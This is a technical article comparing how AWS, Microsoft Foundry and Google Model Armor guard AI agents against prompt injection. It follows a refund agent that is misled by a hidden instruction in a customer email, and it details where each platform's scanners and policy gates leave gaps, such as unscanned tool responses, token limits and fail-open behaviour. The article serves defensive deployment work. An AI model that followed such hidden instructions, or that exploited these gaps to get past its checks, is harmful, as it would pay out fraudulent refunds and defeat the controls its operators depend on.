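1. The model writes a tool call for £900, and the agent's software sends it to the gateway.
2. The policy engine receives the user's identity, the name of the tool and the parameters of the call. It receives neither the email nor the model's reasons.
3. If any forbid rule matches the call, the gateway refuses it.
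4. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the gateway forwards the call.
5. If no rule matches, the gateway refuses the call. The £900 refund stops here, because 900 is not below 500.

The order of the rules makes no difference, and for ordinary Cedar rules the same request always produces the same decision.

A manipulated model cannot bypass this check, because the policy engine does not interpret prose. Even if the email leads the model to treat the refund as urgent or approved by a manager, the engine still compares 900 with 500. AWS recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor, since it can propose actions but needs other software to carry them out. The user's identity comes from a token issued at sign-in, which the model cannot alter. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway also omits any that the rules would always refuse.

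However, the model supplies the parameters. Another of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and the policy engine reads that date from the tool call. If the model supplies a wrong date, because of an injection or an ordinary mistake, a refund the retailer meant to forbid can go through. The retailer's payment system should therefore look up the date itself. The rules also apply only to calls that pass through the gateway, so they don't cover calls the agent's program makes directly to the payment system with its own password.

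### Guardrail scores inside the rules

Since June 2026 customers have been able to combine permission rules with detection. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checks on the inputs of every call to a tool, agent or model behind the gateway, and on the outputs of every authorised action. One kind of rule can forbid a call whose prompt-attack score exceeds a threshold, and another can withhold what a tool returns. If the retailer places its mail tool behind the gateway and writes a rule of the second kind for it, the gateway can scan the email before the model reads it, without hooks in the agent's code.

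Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, set up such a gateway and used it to block violent messages. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, so a guardrail rule alone would have blocked harmless messages too. To avoid this, Jinno added a rule that permits every call unless a guardrail rule blocks it. This was reasonable for testing a content filter, but it would be dangerous for the refund agent. The gateway would be only another detector, and a £900 refund would go through whenever the classifier missed the email.

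The test also shows that a deployer has to find out a lot by trying. A violent sentence in Japanese was blocked three times out of four, probably because its score varied around the threshold. One rule written for two model services blocked even harmless requests to one of them, while separate rules worked. A rule on outputs was written for complete replies, so when the agent sent its reply piece by piece, as many chatbots do, the gateway blocked all of it. The failures Jinno reports for the combined rule and for these replies at least blocked too much instead of too little.

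The number of regions (the groups of data centres that Amazon offers separately) where a feature is available varies. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) listed thirteen regions for permission rules, while the June announcement listed five for guardrail checks. AWS's *Temporal policies* has the longest list, for rules that consider a session's history.

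| Feature | Regions listed | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | 13, including London, Frankfurt and Ireland (March 2026) | Refuse any call that no rule permits |
| Guardrail checks in rules | 5: N. Virginia, London, Stockholm, Sydney and Tokyo (June 2026) | Thresholds of 0.2 for harmful content, 0.4 for prompt attacks and 0.2 for sensitive information |
| Rules on session history | 16, including São Paulo and Spain | Refuse any call that no rule permits |

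According to these lists, a retailer with its gateway in London could use all three features. If the gateway were in Frankfurt, the retailer could limit refunds at the gateway but would have to scan emails in its own code.

### Requiring approval for large refunds

Suppose the retailer now wants an employee to approve every refund of £100 or more. A Cedar rule covers only the current call, so it cannot check whether someone has already approved the refund. AWS therefore created Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that it released as open source in August 2026. A Dogwood rule can also use earlier events in the same session, a series of calls that the customer's software has grouped under one identifier.

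AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) includes a similar rule for an agent that trades shares at a private bank. Trades above $25,000 need an adviser's approval, each approval covers one trade, and smaller trades need none. The retailer's rule would permit a refund in either of two cases:

- The amount is below £100.
- The approval tool has reported an approval for the same order and the same amount within the past hour, and no refund has gone through since.

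The table shows what happens after the classifier has missed a hidden instruction in an email.

| Refund the agent requests | Employee's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £900 | Not asked | The gateway refuses it |
| £900 | Rejects it after checking the order | The gateway refuses it |
| £900 | Approves it without checking | The wrong refund goes through |
| £40, for a kettle that arrived intact | Not asked | The wrong refund goes through |

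An unapproved £900 refund fails whatever score the classifier gave the email, and even if the classifier never scanned it. The £40 refund succeeds because it is the kind of payment the retailer built the agent to make. A lower limit would reduce the loss from each wrong refund but give employees more refunds to approve.

Dogwood can cap the total paid in one session, but the count restarts with each new session. If the retailer opens a session for each email, which fits AWS's advice to keep sessions narrow, 25 malicious emails could produce 25 refunds of £40. A cap of £40 or more per session would not prevent this £1,000 loss. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a session limit is not a security control against a determined caller, because the caller supplies the session's identifier. The retailer would need a daily limit on all refunds in the payment system.

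The rule also has to establish that a person gave the approval. In AWS's trading example, the rule looks for a call to the approval tool with "approved" in its *input*. If the agent can call this tool, the model writes that input and could supply the approval itself. In an example on share sales, AWS requires a positive answer in the tool's *output*, for the same shares in the same quantity. The retailer should follow the share-sale example and connect a tool that gets its answer from an employee.

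Finally, the retailer has to check its other rules. A call goes through if it matches at least one permit rule and no forbid rule. If the retailer had kept a rule like Jinno's that permits every call, the approval rule would have no effect, because the £900 refund would match the broader rule.

### Fixed limits first, and people where they can still pay attention

Amazon's own principles recommend starting with a rule of this kind. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked industry how to secure agents, and AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's reply. AWS recommends that organisations apply secure development practices to every component, including repeated testing of the models, and keep their traditional security controls. It also recommends that they begin with fixed controls outside the agent and give the agent more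 autonomy based on continuing evaluation.

AWS calls the fixed controls a "security box" through which every interaction between the agent and the outside world must pass. It tells organisations not to rely on the agent's reasoning, its internal guardrails or instructions in its prompt to enforce security, since prompt injection can override instructions. AWS treats Bedrock Guardrails as a complement to the box. By this standard, a retailer should set refund limits before attaching a guardrail to the model. AWS expects that specialised agents may one day replace some of the fixed limits. Security at the boundary would then depend partly on a model's judgement, which has the weaknesses that the box is meant to contain.

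For high-consequence actions, including financial transactions, AWS recommends that a person make the final decision at first. Taken literally, this would include the £40 refund. But AWS also warns that if every action needs approval, the volume may overwhelm reviewers until approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate". Responsibility then moves to people "who have been placed in a position to fail". If the agent proposed 400 refunds a day, an employee who spent one minute on each would need almost seven hours, and a minute is hardly enough to compare a complaint with an order. The £100 limit is a compromise that lets small refunds through without a person's approval so that someone has time to examine the large ones.

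AWS proposes raising such limits based on evidence. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the three agree over a long period, it can replace prior approval with later review for that type of action. This is sensible, but the first two records are weak evidence alone. An employee may agree with the agent every time because it is always right or because they have stopped reading its recommendations. Only the outcome can show which, and the retailer may never learn that a kettle it refunded had arrived intact.

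AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents by how much freedom they have, using meeting scheduling as an example. A Scope 1 agent can search calendars but cannot change them. A Scope 2 agent prepares an invitation and waits for approval. A Scope 3 agent, once a person has given it the task, sends the invitation without asking. A Scope 4 agent identifies the need for a meeting by itself. For each scope, AWS describes controls in six areas: identity, memory, logging, guardrails and isolation, limits on action, and coordination with other systems.

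The refund agent doesn't fit into one scope. With the approval rule, it has Scope 2 autonomy for large refunds and Scope 3 for small ones. If incoming emails start it without anyone's request, it is closer to Scope 4, for which AWS wants the most sophisticated controls, including automated containment. Classifying each type of action seems more useful here than classifying the whole agent, and AWS recommends expanding autonomy one operation or workflow at a time.

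### What it costs to write good rules

The policy engine applies the rules as the retailer wrote them, which may not be what the retailer meant. Even in AWS's own examples, some rules don't match their stated requirements. In the documentation's refund example, the requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so John could not refund exactly $500. The mismatch in the trading agent post is more serious. The rule that should cap a session's trades at $60,000 adds up a cost field from requests for market prices instead of from trades, so a bank that copied it would not have that cap.

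Software can detect some mistakes in the rules. A customer can describe a rule in plain English, and a language model will translate it into Cedar. An analysis program then treats the rules as mathematical formulas and looks for contradictions. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold-level customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for them. Since forbid overrides permit, those customers could get no refunds through the agent, and the analysis reports the conflict. It can also show whether an edited rule permits more than the old one did. But it cannot detect that the retailer wrote £1,000 when it meant £100, because both limits are logically sound.

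This analysis is not available for rules about a session's history. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because such rules do not support Cedar's automated reasoning tools. The retailer would therefore have less help with its approval rule than with a simple limit. InfoQ also describes an easily missed mistake, in which one word changes what a rule permits. Suppose an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up *requests* denies the third transfer, but a rule that adds up *responses* permits all three because no transfer has been completed yet.

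When a customer adds or updates a rule about session history, AWS ends the open sessions. The new sessions start with no history, so an employee may have to approve the same refund again. A policy engine can hold at most 25 such rules, and none can use history more than 24 hours old.

The retailer can test a rule by first running it in LOG_ONLY mode, in which the engine evaluates the rule on real traffic and records the result without acting on it. New rules are active by default. For guardrail thresholds, AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends collecting days or weeks of representative traffic and comparing the scores with examples labelled as harmless or malicious. AWS also reports how many decisions the rule would have changed. A count of zero suggests that the rule will not obstruct current customers, but it gives no evidence that the rule would stop an attack unless the traffic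 contained one.

Customers can put a single rule or the whole policy engine into LOG_ONLY mode, and the engine's setting takes precedence. If the retailer forgets to switch the engine back after testing, its refund rules will still be marked as active, but the gateway will let through every refund they would have blocked. The logs will show each of these refunds.

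## Microsoft Prompt Shields: what is scanned and what must be switched on

Amazon's ready-made agents leave tool responses unscanned unless the customer adds code or a gateway. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, the retailer can set a guardrail to scan tool responses. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's prompt-attack detector, can then examine the malicious email before the model reads it. But this depends on several settings, and a retailer can enable Prompt Shields and still leave its customers' emails unscanned.

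### What each detector looks for

Prompt Shields has one detector for user prompt attacks and another for document attacks, Microsoft's names for direct and indirect prompt injection. Microsoft lists four classes of user prompt attack: attempts to change the system's rules, a made-up conversation inside a single message, role-play that gives the model a persona without limits, and encoded text. The document detector covers the same four classes and six more, which Microsoft defines by the aim of the hidden command:

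| Class | Aim of the hidden command |
|---|---|
| Manipulated content | To falsify, hide or push particular information |
| Access to infrastructure | To create a backdoor or gain privileges |
| Information gathering | To read, change, delete or steal data |
| Availability | To make the model unusable or force wrong answers |
| Fraud | To cheat the user out of money, passwords or information, or to act for the user without authorisation |
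| Malware | To spread malicious software, for example through links |

A hidden instruction to refund an order that had nothing wrong with it would count as fraud, but a false complaint about a cracked kettle contains no command and fits none of the classes. The list also doesn't include detection rates for each class.

The user-prompt detector runs only on user input, while the document detector can also run on tool responses. Neither examines the agent's tool calls or its final output, so once the model has accepted a hidden instruction, Prompt Shields can no longer stop the refund. The retailer can add other controls at the tool call, such as task adherence, which Microsoft recommends for agents that take consequential actions.

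### Agent guardrails are still in preview

In September 2025 customers could not attach these filters to an agent. Skytt (2025) asked how to do so on Microsoft's support forum, in *How to enable Content Filters for Azure AI Foundry Agents?*, and a moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that filters could be applied only to a model deployment, the instance of a model that a customer has set up for its applications. Two months later slbird (2025) announced a public preview of controls for tool calls and tool responses in *Foundry Control Plane*.

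A year later, these controls still seem to be in preview. *Day 22｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (大魔術熊貓工程師, 2026), a developer's article in Chinese, reports that as of 3 August guardrails for models were generally available, but guardrails for agents and both tool points were in preview. Microsoft's documentation labels them the same way. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) summarises the releases at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November. Several agent features left preview there, but the summary does not list the tool points among them.

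The preview label limits how far the retailer can rely on the scan. The preview software covered in Microsoft's guide to agent guardrails comes without a service-level agreement (a commitment on how reliably a service will run), and Microsoft does not recommend it for production. The retailer needs the tool-response point to scan emails in a live system, so it would be relying on a feature that Microsoft has not yet declared ready for live use.

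### Which guardrail the agent gets

A Foundry guardrail is a named set of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to scan for it, and what to do on detection. The retailer can assign a guardrail to a model deployment, an agent, or both.

If an agent and its model both have guardrails, the agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's. Suppose the model's guardrail blocks document attacks, and an employee gives a refund agent a new guardrail with only content filters. The detector for document attacks then no longer runs for that agent. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's.

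These rules apply to prompt agents, for which Microsoft runs the loop of model and tools. Customers can also bring their own code and orchestration in what Jeff (2026), in *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026*, calls hosted agents. For these the guardrail is an optional setting, and leaving it out has a different effect, as Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* explains:

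| Type of agent | What the retailer specifies | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt agent | No guardrail | The model deployment's guardrail |
| Hosted agent | No guardrail setting | No guardrail on the agent |
| Hosted agent | The setting, but no policy name | Microsoft's default guardrail |
| Hosted agent | The setting and a policy name | The named guardrail |
| Agent built elsewhere and registered in Foundry | Not applicable | No Foundry agent guardrail |

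A retailer that moves its refund agent from Microsoft's loop to its own code could therefore lose the agent's guardrail by omitting one optional field. If the new code still calls a Foundry model, the model's guardrail presumably continues to scan those calls. Even with the field filled in, the hosted agent's guardrail may not scan tool responses, since Microsoft mentions only the prompts the agent receives and the responses it returns. The retailer can retrieve the agent's definition after deployment to check that the policy is there.

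Microsoft's default guardrail, Microsoft.DefaultV2, applies to models unless the deployer chooses another. Microsoft's default safety policies list hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material (such as copyrighted text) and user prompt injection attacks as risks, but not document attacks. A retailer that keeps the defaults should therefore expect protection against a customer who types an attack into a chat window, but not against one who hides it in an email.

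The guardrail system covers the models that Azure sells through Foundry, except audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If customers could also leave voice messages, no guardrail would scan the transcription step, so the retailer would have to scan the transcript when passing it to the refund agent.

Microsoft is stricter about harmful content than about prompt injection. Customers need its approval to switch off the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft lists only these four filters as controls that customers can override but not delete, so the retailer can apparently remove the prompt-attack detectors without approval. For an agent that pays refunds, it would make more sense to be stricter about injection.

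The content filters also have confusing labels. A filter set to "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards, while one set to "High" flags only the most severe content. Microsoft wrongly describes Low as the least restrictive setting and High as the most restrictive. A retailer that chose High to be cautious would let more content through.

### Two configurations of the refund agent

Suppose the retailer builds the refund agent as a prompt agent. It connects the mailbox, the order database and the payment system through OpenAPI, a standard format for describing a web service so that other software can call it. The retailer might set up Prompt Shields in either of these ways:

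| Control | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt attacks | Block at user input | Block at user input |
| Document attacks | Block at user input | Block at user input and tool response |

Both configurations have both detectors switched on and set to block. The malicious email then arrives.

1. The retailer's software asks the agent to handle the next message. Prompt Shields scans this request in both configurations and finds nothing, because the request is harmless.
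2. The mail tool returns the email. In configuration A nothing scans it, and the model reads the hidden instruction. In configuration B the document detector scans everything the tool returned.
3. In configuration A the model may now request the wrong refund. In configuration B, if the detector recognises the attack, the agent stops before the email reaches its memory. If the detector misses the attack, the run continues as in configuration A.

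Configuration A never blocks a hidden instruction in an email, however good the detector is, and the retailer might not notice this when it tests the guardrail. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* (2026) recommends trying both normal and adversarial prompts, but an employee who types an attack into Foundry's test window tests only the scan of user input, and both configurations could pass that test. To tell them apart, the retailer has to send a test email containing a hidden instruction through the mail tool.

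Configuration B also depends on how the retailer connects its mailbox. Scanning at the tool points works only with the eight tools that Microsoft lists as supporting it: OpenAPI, Azure Functions, Browser Automation and five tools for searching or retrieving data, such as Azure AI Search and two Bing tools. 大魔術熊貓工程師 warns that customers cannot assume that Foundry scans their own Python functions or tools on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If the retailer replaced its OpenAPI mail tool with one from an MCP server, configuration B might protect it no better than configuration A, even though the guardrail settings had not changed.

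The article therefore recommends that an automated check before each release verify that the agent has a guardrail and that the risks, intervention points, actions and tools it covers match what the deployer intended.

Blocking can also interrupt legitimate work, because the agent stops immediately after a detection in a tool response. Microsoft specifies that after a blocked tool call, the agent does nothing more until it receives new user input, and the same presumably holds for a blocked tool response. If the retailer had asked the agent to work through 50 emails in one run, a false positive on the third could leave 48 customers waiting. Starting a new run for each email would limit the delay to one customer.

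Even when it works, configuration B looks for attacks and doesn't check whether the user has permission. 大魔術熊貓工程師 gives the example of an employee who politely asks an agent to approve a colleague's expenses. The text is harmless, but the employee has no right to make the request. In the article's design, the application first decides whether the action is allowed. A detector can then block an allowed action, but it can't override a refusal. The author tried this on six invented cases with simulated detector results, which tests the order of decisions but not the accuracy of Microsoft's detectors.

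Microsoft is developing fixed rules of this kind for Foundry guardrails. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) mentions an agent that attempts a transaction above its authorised limit, much like the £900 refund that Amazon's gateway would refuse. But Brady lists guardrails with custom rules as in private preview, open only to selected customers. Most retailers on Foundry would still have to enforce a refund limit in their own software or in the payment system.

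### Calling the model without a Foundry agent

The retailer could also write the whole loop itself and use Foundry only to run the model. The tool points would be unavailable because they exist only for agents. The document detector can still scan the email on its way to the model, but the retailer's code has to mark where the email begins and ends, using document tags that Microsoft provides. Microsoft also asks developers to escape the text between the tags, which means writing accented letters, line breaks and similar characters as codes so that the safety system can read it correctly.

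The API version also matters. Microsoft recommends version 2024-02-01 for production but tells customers to use 2024-04-01-preview or later to detect indirect attacks. It also advises testing preview features outside production first. A developer who followed only the production advice would choose a version too old for indirect attack detection, which the refund agent needs most.

A request can also specify a different guardrail, which overrides the model deployment's guardrail for that call. The retailer therefore has to review its code as well as the settings in the Foundry portal.

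For models, the retailer can set each detector to annotate or block. If the document detector is set to block and recognises the attack, the request fails. If it is set to annotate, the model processes the email as usual, and its answer comes back with the note *detected: true, filtered: false*. The answer may contain a request for the wrong refund, but the retailer's code can still read the note and cancel the refund before issuing it. If nobody wrote that check, the refund goes out even though the attack was detected.

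Microsoft says "annotate and block" is the only action available to Foundry agents, but its description of the intervention points includes an annotate-only control on the output of "this model or agent". The retailer should test what its agent does after a detection before relying on either description.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting is a preview feature that makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, whether or not the detector has recognised an attack. Foundry re-encodes the document in base64, which writes any data with 64 plain characters ("refund" becomes "cmVmdW5k"), and adds formatting that marks it as less trusted. A hidden instruction then no longer looks like one from the designer or the user.

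The model still has to decode the email to handle the complaint, so it also reads the hidden instruction. Spotlighting marks the passage more clearly as data, which can reduce successful injections but cannot rule them out.

Microsoft leaves spotlighting off by default. The feature itself is free, but the customer pays for the extra tokens its base64 encoding creates. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so a plain English email of 3,000 characters grows to 4,000. The token count can grow even faster, because a common word that was one token may become several. Encoding may also push large documents over the model's input limit. The model occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer, which could confuse end users.

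Spotlighting works only with models called through Chat Completions, one of Foundry's interfaces. The retailer could use it in an agent loop that it runs itself, but it is unclear whether a Foundry agent can use it. Microsoft states that spotlighting has no effect on agents, even if the agent's guardrail includes it. But Microsoft also says, in its guided setup for agents, that Foundry enables spotlighting when the customer answers that the agent calls external tools. Until Microsoft resolves the contradiction, the retailer should assume that its agent does not have spotlighting.

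### Why Microsoft leaves the choice to deployers

Microsoft argues that no single default suits every agent, because their purposes differ and even two agents on the same model may need different guardrails. Its guided setup therefore asks who will use the agent, where its inputs come from, and whether it handles sensitive data, calls external tools, takes consequential actions or works with code. Foundry then recommends controls, which the customer can edit.

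If only the retailer's support staff operate the refund agent, "internal teams" is the natural answer to the question about users, and Foundry then applies lighter controls meant for trusted users. Because the agent's most dangerous text comes from strangers, the retailer has to compensate by declaring the outside inputs and external tools in its later answers.

The other reason is false positives. Microsoft wants agents to be usable as well as safe, and a detector that blocks genuine complaints makes the refund agent less useful. Microsoft advises customers with too many false positives to switch from block to annotate, review which classes of attack cause them, and consider exempting trusted sources. This advice is hard to follow for the refund agent because annotation alone may be unavailable to agents, and the retailer cannot treat customers' emails as a trusted source. Foundry's results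 for each detector also do not name the class of attack, so the retailer would have to infer it from the flagged emails.

Microsoft estimates that scanning also adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each intervention point. In configuration B, Foundry scans the opening request and the responses from the mailbox, the order database and the payment system. At that rate, these four scans would add 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. A customer waiting for an answer by email would not notice, but the deployer of a voice assistant or a very busy service might have reason to scan less.

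These reasons justify letting customers adjust the controls. They are weaker reasons for leaving document attack detection off by default, since customers could switch it off if it caused trouble. Under the current default, a retailer that never considers the setting gets no document scan, and may not find out until a refund goes wrong.

Microsoft's Safety Rubric Evaluators, also in preview, can measure the trade-off. They give an agent one score for whether it did something forbidden and another for whether it refused something legitimate. Microsoft keeps the scores separate because an agent could avoid every unsafe output by refusing all ambiguous requests. The retailer could run the evaluators before and after switching on the document detector, as long as its test cases include ordinary complaints as well as attacks.

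### Setting a minimum for the whole company

A large retailer may have dozens of teams building agents, and any of them could choose configuration A. Administrators can set minimum controls through Azure Policy, Microsoft's service for applying rules to everything a company runs on Azure. They can apply these controls to a whole subscription (the account under which a company groups and pays for its Azure services) or to one group of resources within it. The required controls can include protection against both jailbreaks and indirect attacks.

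Azure Policy can enforce a requirement in two ways. With *Audit*, it reports a violation but lets the team continue. With *Deny*, which only some policies support, it refuses to create or update anything that breaks the rule. Deny does not fix existing resources, so an older refund agent without the required scan would show up as a violation in the compliance view but keep running without the scan until someone fixed it. Microsoft also lets administrators exempt specific model deployments, for example in test environments or in older systems that cannot meet the new requirements.

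The requirement may also not cover agents. Microsoft's instructions describe guardrail policies as minimum controls for *model deployments*, but an agent's own guardrail replaces the model's, so a team could keep a compliant model and attach a weaker guardrail to the agent that uses it. The newer compliance view, which Microsoft described in November 2026, also checks agents and can report that one lacks a required protection. Before relying on it, an administrator should assign configuration A to a test agent and check whether Azure Policy reports the missing scan of tool responses.

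Hosted agents need a separate decision because their guardrail is optional. Azure Policy can restrict which types of agent a company's teams may deploy, so the retailer could prohibit hosted agents until it can reliably check that each one specifies a guardrail. For agents that run on Microsoft's own loop, the administrator would still have to compare each agent's tools with the list of tools that support scanning.

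## Google Model Armor: company-wide minimum settings and their limits

Google's guardrail service, Model Armor, lets a company set a company-wide minimum, called a floor setting. A retailer could use one to require injection detection in the guardrails that its teams create. But individual projects can opt out, and the floor setting has no effect on text that never reaches Model Armor.

### Filters and confidence levels

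Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes four groups of filters. The first screens for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and child sexual abuse material. Customers cannot switch off the check for child sexual abuse material. The second group screens for sensitive data such as credit card numbers, the third for malicious links, and the fourth for prompt injections and jailbreaks.

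A template is a saved set of filters with a confidence level for each. The prompt-attack detector has three levels:

| Level | What the detector flags | Risk of false positives, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| High | Only text that is almost certainly an attack | Very low |
| Medium and above | Text with a medium or high likelihood of being an attack | Moderate |
| Low and above | Text with even a slight sign of an attack | High |

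As with Microsoft's content filters, "High" is the most lenient setting. Google Cloud suggests that "Low and above" may suit injection detection where a missed attack would be critical, but it also advises customers to start with one of the other two levels. It gives no detection rates for any level, so the retailer would have to compare all three on its own labelled emails.

The template also determines whether the service annotates a detected attack ("inspect only") or blocks it ("inspect and block"). Google recommends starting with "inspect only" to see how much legitimate traffic a filter would block. Inspecting produces no useful information unless the customer enables Cloud Logging, Google's log service.

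The detector changes over time. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) announced better detection in October for emails and other content from Workspace, Google's office software. This would help the refund agent, but only on the endpoints that serve the US or the EU as a whole. A British retailer that runs its template in Google's London region would not get the improvement.

### How a project can escape the floor

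Google Cloud arranges a customer's resources in a hierarchy. The organisation covers the whole company, a folder groups several projects, and a project might hold a single application such as the refund agent. An administrator can set minimum settings at any of these levels.

Suppose the retailer's head office sets a floor for the organisation that requires injection detection at "Medium and above". Model Armor then rejects a team's template set to "High", because it is less strict than the floor, but accepts one set to "Low and above". However, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, each project can also override the inherited floor with "Custom" or remove it with "Disable". To enforce its minimum, the head office therefore has to control who holds the administrator role for floor settings.

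Even a team that wants more protection can accidentally weaken its project's floor. If the company requires the malicious-link filter and the project's custom floor requires only injection detection, the project appears to lose the link requirement. The team should repeat the company's requirements in its own floor.

An organisation's floor also doesn't scan anything itself. It checks template settings, and an administrator has to switch on scanning for live traffic in each project. A team that doesn't create a template or switch on scanning therefore complies with the floor but has no protection. If the retailer had 40 projects, the head office would have to configure each one, though it could automate this with Terraform, a tool for managing cloud settings through code.

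Turning on scanning may not block anything. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, when an administrator uses Google's command-line tool to apply a project's minimum settings to calls to Gemini, Google's family of models, Model Armor only inspects those calls by default. The administrator needs a second command to turn on blocking.

A developer can also name a template in a call to Gemini, and that template overrides the floor for the call. A new template has to meet the floor's detection thresholds, but Google does not mention a check on its enforcement type. A template that only inspects might therefore override a floor that blocks, and the retailer should test for this. Templates that predate the floor are another gap. According to an older version of Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, they trigger a warning in the paid tiers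 of Google's security dashboard.

Since October 2026, the head office has also been able to write Google Cloud organisation policies that require particular filters in every new or updated template. These policies too govern only templates, so they don't protect a project that doesn't use one.

### Which traffic reaches Model Armor

Several Google services can call Model Armor without changes to the agent's code once an administrator has configured them. Each service in the table can either inspect only or inspect and block. When a customer's own program calls Model Armor through the REST API, Model Armor only reports what it finds, and the program is responsible for any blocking.

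| Route | Controlled by | Are tool responses scanned? | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to Gemini models | Floor or template | Not specified | No documents or streamed answers |
| Google's own MCP servers | Floor | Yes | Doesn't cover other companies' servers |
| Agent Gateway, which carries agents' traffic | Template | Yes, from MCP servers | No documents |
| Gemini Enterprise, an app for employees | Template | Yes, including web search results | Skips the organisation's own custom agents |
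| Apigee, a gateway for software interfaces | Template | Yes, including web search results | Covers only traffic through Apigee |
| Service Extensions, for load balancers | Template | Yes, from MCP servers | Covers only traffic through the load balancer |
| REST API | Template | If the customer's code submits them | The customer's code has to block |

Model Armor does not cover every agent in Gemini Enterprise, a gap that is easy to overlook. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* lists the app's assistant, Google's agents and agents that employees build in the app as covered. But if the retailer's developers wrote the refund agent with Google's Agent Development Kit and offered it to support staff in the same app, Model Armor would not screen the staff's interactions with it.

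Suppose instead that the refund agent runs on Gemini, reads a Gmail inbox through Google's MCP server, and pays refunds through an MCP server that belongs to the retailer. The project's minimum settings cover Gemini calls and Google's MCP servers, include injection detection, and block what they detect.

1. The retailer's software asks the agent to handle the next message. Model Armor scans the request and finds nothing.
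2. The agent calls the Gmail tool. Model Armor scans the call and the email that comes back, so it can stop a hidden instruction before the model reads it.
3. If the detector misses the instruction, the model may request a wrong refund. This call goes to the retailer's own server, which the floor does not cover.

In the second step, the minimum settings cover the tool response that Amazon's ready-made agents leave unscanned. To scan the third step, the retailer would need Agent Gateway, which can send both the tool call and its response to Model Armor. For outgoing traffic, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* limits this protection to MCP servers, services that use OpenAI's format, and a protocol for communication between agents. As with Amazon's checkpoint on tool calls, the scan would probably add less protection than a fixed refund limit.

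Even on Google's own MCP servers, Model Armor does not scan notifications, streamed messages, the list of available tools or the resources a server offers for reading. The model may read the tool list, so a malicious tool description could influence the model. Google controls the descriptions on its own servers, but the retailer should still check whether its mail connection uses streaming, because streamed messages would not be scanned.

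### A 200-page attachment

The Gmail route scans only text, so the retailer itself has to send attachments to the REST API. Model Armor can extract text from PDFs, plain text and CSV files, and Word, PowerPoint and Excel documents. It skips files larger than 4 MB entirely.

Suppose a customer attaches a 3 MB PDF with 200 pages of correspondence. At 2,000 characters a page, it contains about 100,000 tokens by Google's rule of four characters per token. Google Cloud limits the prompt-attack detector to 65,536 tokens, or about 131 of those pages. Assuming the detector scans from the beginning, it misses about the last 69 pages.

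The result depends on what the detector finds in the part it reads:

| Where the PDF contains a hidden instruction | Detector's result |
|---|---|
| Page 50, and the detector recognises it | MATCH_FOUND |
| Page 50, and the detector misses it | EXECUTION_SKIPPED |
| Page 180 | EXECUTION_SKIPPED |
| Nowhere | EXECUTION_SKIPPED |

The program should treat EXECUTION_SKIPPED as an incomplete scan. If it blocks only on MATCH_FOUND, the agent will read all 200 pages even though the detector has examined less than two-thirds of the text. Google's integrated services may need the same check for long text messages, because Google describes blocking as the response to a violation, and an incomplete scan is not a violation.

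Each filter has its own limit. The sensitive-data filter accepts about 130,000 tokens of English text, so it would search the whole PDF for card numbers. The link filter checks only the first 256 web addresses.

The retailer can avoid the problem by splitting the text into two overlapping parts. Pages 1 to 101 and pages 100 to 200 would each contain about 50,500 tokens, well within the limit. Model Armor examines each request independently, so without the overlap, an instruction that ran across the break might not appear whole in either part. The agent should read the document only if both parts return NO_MATCH_FOUND. Alternatively, the retailer could extract the text and use Model Armor's real-time streaming mode, which has no token limit.

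According to Google Cloud, the limit rose from 2,000 tokens (four pages of this PDF) in May 2025 to 10,000 tokens (20 pages) that July. The current limit dates from August 2026. Few emails come close to it, so for the refund agent it matters mainly for attachments.

Model Armor can screen images only on Google Cloud's US and EU multi-region endpoints. The API's standard methods accept one image per request, without accompanying text, so the retailer would have to submit the email, the photograph of the cracked kettle and any other photographs separately. Model Armor does not screen audio or video or decode encoded text, and it screens each message without reference to earlier ones.

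Google has tested the injection and harmful-content filters in nine languages: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The filters may work in other languages, but the quality may vary. A retailer with customers in Poland should therefore test the filters on Polish emails before relying on them.

### When Model Armor fails

When a guardrail can't scan text, it can either let the text through (fail open) or stop everything (fail closed). Calls to Gemini fail open if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is unavailable in the region. Google Cloud then skips the scan and continues with the request, even if the retailer chose "inspect and block". In that mode, configuration errors, such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota, still produce an error message.

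Google's MCP servers differ in how they handle requests from jurisdictions where Model Armor is unavailable. Google Cloud lists Gmail among the servers that always call Model Armor when the customer has enabled it, even if they have to call it in another jurisdiction. A few other servers skip the scan without writing an error or log entry, so an administrator who sees no detections in the logs could wrongly conclude that there were no attacks.

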